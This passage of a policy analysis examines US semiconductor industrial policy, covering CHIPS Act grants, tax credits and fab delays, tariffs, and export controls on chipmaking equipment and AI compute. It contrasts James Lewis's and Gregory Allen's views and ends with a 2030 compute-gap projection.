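Samsung's project in Texas shows what the subsidies are worth. The company expected to spend $37 billion on fabs in Austin and Taylor, and the government awarded it about $4.7 billion. If all the spending also qualified for the original 25 percent tax credit, the sums would be:

Grant: 4.7 ÷ 37 = about 12.8 percent of the cost

Tax credit: 0.25 × 37 = $9.25 billion, or 25 percent

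Cost left to Samsung: 37 − 4.7 − 9.25 = about $23 billion

An unsubsidised plant abroad would then be cheaper only if it cost less than $23 billion, so the support would offset construction costs in Texas up to about 61 percent higher than those abroad (37 ÷ 23 = 1.61). This is a generous upper limit because some spending may not qualify for the credit, running costs continue for years after construction, and foreign governments subsidise their fabs too.

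In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 percent, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that grants of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. With both, a company could receive up to 39 percent of its costs, slightly more than Samsung's 37.8 percent in the example. This shifts support from negotiated grants to the simpler kind of subsidy that Lewis preferred.

The credit applies only to fabs whose construction begins before December 31, 2026. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) wants Congress to let it expire because he regards it as a subsidy for data centres and the AI boom.

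### The critics' case

In *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (2025), Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes how industrial policy can go wrong. Governments waste money because they know less about the market than companies do. Officials and companies may trade favours. Worse, both come to depend on the program, so it continues after its purpose has gone. Officials must also pick technologies years ahead, and the chips the Act targets will no longer be advanced in a decade. Once chipmakers receive help, steelmakers and shipbuilders will ask for it too.

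Lewis answered only some of these objections. He cited an OECD finding that 10 of 11 countries with major chip industries used subsidies, so an American refusal to subsidize would not create a free market. He expected any glut to be temporary because demand for chips kept growing. He did not answer the question of how to end a subsidy, which is the more serious problem because each new generation of chips needs another expensive round of fabs.

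Scissors himself supported the Act. Private construction spending on computer and electronics plants rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. This is better evidence than the larger totals that the industry and the White House often quote, because it counts money spent rather than promised. But it does not isolate the Act's effect. The Congressional Research Service cites research showing that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the bill. They may have been anticipating the subsidy, but AI demand and tariff threats later gave them other reasons to expand.

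Kannan and Feldgoise object that building more American fabs would not be enough to secure the supply of chips. In 2019, by an industry estimate, 38 percent of the value added in assembly, testing and packaging came from China and another 43 percent from elsewhere in East Asia. An American fab that sends its wafers to East Asia for these steps is still exposed to a war or blockade. More fabs also would not prevent shortages caused by bad planning. Carmakers ran short of chips in the pandemic partly because they had cancelled their orders, as Lewis also observed.

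They add that the government set no measurable targets, so nobody could tell how many fabs would be enough. They also question whether fabrication was the best use of the money, since chip design accounted for 30 percent of the industry's value added in 2019 and fabrication for 19 percent. Lewis's concern about Taiwan is a counterargument to the last point, because designs are of little use without somewhere to make the chips. He agreed with them about packaging and did not address targets.

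The jobs argument was weaker still, and Lewis relied little on it. The industry association expected the program to create about 89,000 jobs in fabs. Kannan and Feldgoise cite another estimate of 27,000 jobs, only 4,400 of them for low-skilled technical workers. ITIF's *chips act generated jobs in affected counties* (2026) credits the Act with several thousand jobs so far, based on a study of 149 counties that already had chip activity.

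### Awards, delays and the American share

By the end of January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects. TSMC received the most, up to $11.6 billion including loans, followed by Intel with $7.9 billion. Three Asian companies (TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix) received almost half the total. In that sense the program relied on allies and partners, but it paid their companies to move production to America, whereas Lewis wanted to spread production among their countries.

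Another 12 companies with preliminary agreements had no final award on public record by June 2026. One was Bosch of Germany. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, presents Bosch's chip plant in California as a model of cooperation with allies.

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the clearest success. Scissors reports that the share of its chips that work is comparable to that at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and in 2022 the United States had no capacity to make such advanced chips. Most of the other large projects have been delayed, the Congressional Research Service reported in July 2026.

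| Fab | Start of production, first plan | Later announced date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled installers |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2026 | 2027 | Uncertain federal funding; AI demand later shortened the delay |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Reportedly slow federal funding |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
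| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies |

Lewis's estimate of three years now looks optimistic for an American fab. TSMC announced its second Arizona plant in December 2022, and even on the shortened schedule the plant will take about five years. Lewis's fear of missing an investment cycle was reasonable, but money was not the only obstacle.

The Act's effect on the American share of world capacity will also take time. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected US capacity to triple between 2022 and 2032. CSIS reports that the association expected the US share to rise only from 10 to 14 percent over that period, and to fall to 8 percent without the Act. The gain is small because capacity is also expected to grow elsewhere. If US capacity triples but its share rises by only two-fifths, world capacity must more than double. These are an industry group's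 forecasts, and delays since then have made them less certain.

Lutnick made a much bolder prediction in December 2026, when he said American-made chips would supply half of domestic consumption, up from less than 2 percent when President Trump returned to office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*. Because this is a forecast, and of the share of American consumption rather than world capacity, it can't be used to update the 10 percent figure.

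### Intel, packaging and tariffs

In August 2025 the government converted Intel's funding into shares. It agreed to release $8.9 billion in return for 9.9 percent of the company, which would make it the largest shareholder. It also freed Intel from the construction milestones in the original grant. If Intel no longer owns at least 51 percent of its chip manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of that business.

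Some analysts now describe Intel as a possible national champion, the kind of company Lewis said industrial policy required. The deal also shows why his position was unstable, since a government that owns a tenth of one chipmaker has a reason to favour it over competitors that it also subsidises. The government gave Intel a grant first and became an owner later, whereas in Lewis's wartime example the state started as the owner and then sold. When the government took its stake, Intel was still looking for enough customers to justify the Ohio fab.

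Spending has shifted slightly towards the steps that Lewis told allies to prefer. About 95 percent of the Act's incentives had gone to fabrication, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. In July 2026 the Commerce Department announced letters of intent worth $874 million for seven companies, for work including advanced packaging, memory and optical links between chips. Cytera welcomes this as support for critical bottlenecks and, like Lewis, thinks the United States should rely on allies for much of the rest. But the sum equals only about 2 percent of the earlier grants and loans, and is aimed at AI hardware, not the cheap components whose loss worried Lewis.

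Trump argued that tariffs on imported chips would bring factories to America without subsidies. He called the Act a "horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025, the day after TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona. He credited his tariff threats for that investment.

In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips, with seven exemptions (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The most important exemption, for data centres, let $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country almost untaxed in the first half of the year (Hsiao 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A government review of the exemption was due on July 1 but had not appeared by late August. A trade group for technology companies, which would pay much of the added tariff, estimated that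 ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year.

Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty under a planned wider tariff, while those that did not build there should expect to pay (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Such a rule would tax a chip from a Japanese or South Korean fab if its maker had not built in the United States, even if no Chinese company was involved. Scissors considers tariffs on reliable partners misguided unless they stop Chinese goods from entering through third countries. Such tariffs also conflict directly with Lewis's allied supply chain, in which chips from friendly countries are part of the solution.

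## Export controls: from chipmaking equipment to AI compute

Lewis wanted to limit what China could buy, as well as subsidise chip production at home and among allies. In 2021 he recommended tighter export controls, but about two years later he was calling such controls "a relic", though he still supported blocking chipmaking equipment.

### Lewis's advice from 2019 to 2023

In CSIS's *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2019), Lewis advised the department on controls it was considering for emerging technologies, chiefly robotics and AI. He wanted it to restrict know-how, intellectual property and production equipment, but generally not finished products. A buyer who owns a product still has to work out how to make it, and Lewis thought China could do that in only a few fields. For example, he saw no unacceptable risk in selling graphics processing units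 (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on, to commercial users, though some people wanted to stop sales to Chinese smart-car companies. For technologies too new for precise technical limits, he proposed barring transfers to a list of Chinese military and security users while allowing civilian trade to continue.

Lewis was similarly cautious in his September 2019 report, which made avoiding harm to the American economy central to any new limits. In his 2021 comment to the department, published by CSIS, he referred to his May 2020 report on chip exports and argued that American sales made no difference to China's plans: "Continued sales will not disincentivize China."

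That comment called for tighter controls than anything else he wrote. He argued that failing to impose controls would eventually damage both the American chip industry and national security. He would still allow sales of commodity chips to China, but not chips for 5G networks, which he feared would help Beijing build a global system for intercepting communications. He suggested selling Huawei chips for 3G and older equipment, and using 4G chips as leverage to win agreement on China policy from allies such as Germany. Because he saw chipmaking equipment as the chokepoint, he wanted to block sales of the most advanced machines, allow limited sales of older ones, and compensate American suppliers for lost research money.

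When CSIS published *The End of Export Controls*, probably in 2023, Lewis still thought the equipment restrictions had set China back years. But he now wrote that limits on chips had "only accelerated" China's efforts, and he no longer made an exception for 5G.

The two positions are hard to reconcile. If American sales are irrelevant to China's effort, stopping them should not speed it up. Lewis could have argued that Beijing would pay for a chip industry either way, but that a ban turns Chinese companies that preferred American chips into customers for domestic suppliers. He did not say he had changed his mind. Huawei is the likely reason for the shift, because in 2021 he thought the company depended on American supply, and two years later it was planning to use Chinese-made 5G chips.

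Lewis was even more sceptical in a longer CSIS paper, *Rethinking Technology Transfer Policy toward China*. It also appears to date from 2023, since he calls the 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement 27 years old. He wrote that relying on chokepoints offered "limited prospects for success" in a contest lasting years or decades. He preferred to stop China from exporting products based on stolen technology, to make the theft unprofitable. The Japan External Trade Organization supported the paper.

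### The historical examples

Both later texts rely on examples of past controls that Lewis considers failures. In the 1980s a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that made its submarines quieter. The US government then imposed tight controls on American toolmakers, most of which, Lewis writes, went out of business. Limits on satellite parts led European companies to make their own, and American suppliers permanently lost market share. Limits on strong encryption, in place until 1999, gave foreign software companies an opening.

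These cases are mostly evidence of commercial damage. Lewis gives no figures and doesn't separate losses caused by controls from losses to ordinary foreign competition. The damage in the satellite and software cases also depended on foreign suppliers being able to replace American ones. European companies could build satellite parts without American permission, but in 2022 nobody could make an advanced chip without American machines or software. Washington used that dependence to claim authority over chips made abroad.

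The closest parallel Lewis offers to AI chip controls is the attempt in the early 2000s to limit China's access to high-performance computer processors, when Commerce Department officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind". He says it failed because companies make processors in the billions, too many for governments to track, and because buyers can use a larger number of older processors in place of the newest. He adds that the attempt inspired China to try harder to build its own industry.

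The last point is weak, because China had already started two large chip projects in the 1990s. The point about numbers applies less to AI chips, which are far fewer, more expensive and mostly housed in large data centres. Substitution is the best of the three arguments, and it caused problems for the AI chip controls.

But under the old controls, Washington kept raising the speed at which a computer sale needed a licence as ordinary computers improved. In January 2002 it more than doubled the limit for countries such as China. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* recounts that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this approach a "sliding scale" when he announced its end in 2022. Lewis's example is therefore evidence against a limit that rises with the technology, but is weaker evidence about a fixed one.

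In his 2019 comment, Lewis had recommended an American-Japanese agreement on high-performance computer exports as a precedent for AI. He was praising the coordination between the two governments, which can work even if the control itself later fails, but he never compared the two cases.

### The rule of October 7, 2022

On October 7, 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, introduced the controls that moved the dispute from telecom chips to AI. Gregory Allen explained them within days in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. He described four restrictions:

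- **AI chips:** Sellers need a licence for any chip that performs at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS presumes that it will refuse, so this is a ban in practice. A chip must meet both conditions, which leaves out the processors in game consoles.
- **Design software:** American companies dominate the software for designing chips. Foundries anywhere that make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers risk losing their own access to American machines.
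- **Chipmaking equipment:** The limits cover machines for processors at about 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers.
- **Components:** Chinese companies that try to build chipmaking machines cannot buy American parts for them.

BIS had sent letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD about the chip ban a month before it announced the rest of the controls. Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, by one brokerage's estimate, partly because programmers depended on its CUDA software. Chinese chip designers needed customers to improve but could not win them from Nvidia. Critics said the ban would backfire by handing those designers the whole Chinese market.

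Allen called this reasoning sound but answered that the other restrictions block each workaround. A Chinese designer that gains Nvidia's customers cannot have its chips made in Taiwan. If it turns to a Chinese foundry, that foundry cannot buy the machines to make them well. If Chinese companies try to build the machines, they lack the parts. He thought the controls were meant to push China's chipmaking below its existing level, since American suppliers also had to stop servicing machines already in Chinese fabs. He repeated this point to The Wire China.

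Allen's and Lewis's methods differ most here. Lewis judged the controls separately, approving of the equipment controls and rejecting the chip ban. In Allen's account, the chip ban makes sense only because the equipment controls exist. If the equipment controls leak, Chinese designers get a home market protected by the ban and a way to supply it, which is the outcome Lewis warned about.

The controls did leak, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists several mistakes in the 2022 rule. BIS relied too much on the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. It also underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, which is Lewis's substitution argument. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well beyond what the equipment controls were supposed to allow.

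The main gap in the export controls was in older lithography machines. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which Huawei will package as AI chips. Lewis's 2021 advice would not have closed this gap, because he wanted some sales of older equipment to continue. His distinction between chips and the means of making them depends on which machines governments restrict, and he left that decision to BIS.

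### Do AI chips matter enough to deny?

Allen argued for denying AI chips to China on the grounds that leaders in both Washington and Beijing consider AI critical to military and economic power. He also argued that the United States cannot supply Chinese companies without supplying the Chinese military, because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology.

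In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university bought them through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with the newest Xeons. This is direct evidence against Lewis's 2019 proposal to refuse sales to a list of military users and sell to everyone else. Lewis would say the case proves that chip controls fail, but Allen concluded from it that controls on particular buyers fail, so the ban had to cover the whole country.

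In *The End of Export Controls*, Lewis wrote that fears about China using advanced chips for AI reflect "a misunderstanding" of the technology. In his longer CSIS paper, he argued that no single technology guarantees military advantage, because results in war also depend on doctrine, strategy, the size of forces and political will. He had also argued in 2019 that governments cannot control many AI algorithms because they are public.

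Lewis is right about war, but Allen's argument requires only that AI be useful and that compute be hard to replace, not that AI guarantee victory. Lewis does not discuss how much compute AI needs, although a public algorithm is of little use to a company without the processors to run it at scale. Chinese developers have since rented Nvidia chips in other countries, and smugglers have brought restricted ones into China, which is good evidence that compute has commercial value. The military benefit is harder to establish, since the Xeon case shows that the Chinese military wanted American chips but not that it would have been much weaker without them.

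### What Allen's analysis owes to Lewis

The clearest link between the two men is that Allen worked in the program Lewis ran, according to Allen's author note from October 2022. Allen only later became director of the Wadhwani Center, a separate CSIS centre on AI.

The text shows no sign that Allen built on Lewis's work. Allen does not name Lewis, and his funding came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation. Later CSIS writers took the four-part description of the rule from Allen.

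Lewis and Allen both used the idea of a chokepoint, as did others. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published in January 2021, sets out options for controlling equipment chokepoints, design software and exports of chips. Those options are much closer to the 2022 rule than anything Lewis wrote. Allen also counted AI chip designs among the chokepoints, while Lewis treated chips as goods to sell.

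Lewis's distinction reappears in CSIS's April 2025 paper *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, in which Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that controls cannot stop all exports of chip technology but may work on equipment. The resemblance is strong, but anyone who compares a handful of machine makers with a worldwide trade in chips could reach the same conclusion independently. Lewis's documented contribution to the AI compute analysis is therefore limited to leading the program in which a colleague wrote it.

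### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Defenders of controls point out that China wanted its own chips long before the United States restricted them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* dates the modern controls to April 2018, when Washington stopped chip sales to the Chinese telecom company ZTE. A Chinese government roadmap had already set goals for replacing imports in September 2015. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, also calls self-reliance a longstanding Communist Party doctrine.

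This shows that export controls didn't create China's drive to make its own chips, though Lewis never claimed they did. The controls may still have sped it up, because a company can ignore a national target for years while better foreign chips are on sale, and China missed its targets by a wide margin.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Nvidia had 95 percent of that market in 2022. Some of this shift follows automatically from a ban, because buyers who can't get Nvidia chips have to buy something else. Market share also doesn't measure how good the chips are or whether buyers can get enough of them.

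The evidence suggests controls gave Chinese chip designers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win, but also limited what those designers could make. Lewis is probably right about the first effect and gives too little weight to the second.

Lewis's reasoning about chips should also apply to chipmaking machines. Chinese fabs that cannot buy foreign equipment buy from Chinese toolmakers instead, and these have now started mass-producing their own lithography machines. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, warned in 2021 that controls would lead China to do everything itself within 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former SMIC director, expected them to slow China for two to five years. Lewis does not explain why withholding machines would provoke less of a response than withholding chips. His best answer would be that machines take much longer to copy, so the delay outweighs the boost to Chinese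 toolmakers.

### From the H20 to remote access

In 2025 the Trump administration began to relax chip controls in exchange for concessions. After China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, the two governments reached a truce in June. China would license rare-earth exports, and the United States would allow licensed sales of the H20, a weaker AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* criticises both sides for using controls as leverage. The truce broke down in late September, when Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

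In December 2025 the administration also approved sales of the much more powerful H200. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, blames this on fear of the rare-earth controls and thinks Washington may be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term stability.

Lewis favoured selling chips to China, and in 2019 he suggested using access to Western technology as leverage in talks. He wanted China to change its trade practices in return, but in 2025 the United States mainly regained access to the rare earths that China had just withheld.

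By September 2026, when Wessner published his argument that controls only delay China, attention had moved to chips that never enter China. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that BIS was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Allen had noticed part of this problem in 2022. He pointed out that the rule did not cover Chinese-owned data centres abroad, and he worried that their owners would smuggle the chips into China.

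Smuggling also happened on a large scale. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of power for servers and cooling, that is about a million chips.

In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that month, which Dille describes as the first policy response in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

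*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, a milder policy than the 2022 presumption of refusal. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence because of the risk of smuggling, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

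Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

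That is a small installation for a company that trains leading models, and operators must count linked data centres together. Operators already above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence.

Renting compute does not fit Lewis's distinction between chips and the means of making them. A Chinese company that rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia learns nothing about how to manufacture one and still depends on an American supplier that can cut it off. By his reasoning, such rentals are close to the safest business the United States could do with China. Allen sees the danger in the AI that the customer trains, so to him the chip's location makes little difference.

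### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates how two policies would affect the compute gap, which is the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on how fast China increases its own chip production.

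| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap far more if Chinese production stays weak. That supports both Allen's view that the restrictions depend on one another and Lewis's emphasis on equipment, since machines largely determine how many chips China can make.

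The table can also be used to test Lewis's claim that chip controls speed up Chinese production. If he is entirely right, so that selling compute keeps Chinese production weak and refusing to sell makes it strong, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. In every other combination of weak and strong production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. On this measure, controls do no worse than sales even if Lewis is right. But the comparison leaves out lost sales and Chinese retaliation, and it stops in 2030, when the competition he worried about might only be starting.

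Rhodium considers a muddled mix of the two policies most likely. It links the choice between them to a disagreement about how AI will progress. If AI systems can soon build their own successors without human help, a lead of a few years could be decisive, and Wessner's point that controls only delay China would be a weak objection. If progress stays gradual, the United States would be giving up sales for an advantage that shrinks as Chinese fabs improve.
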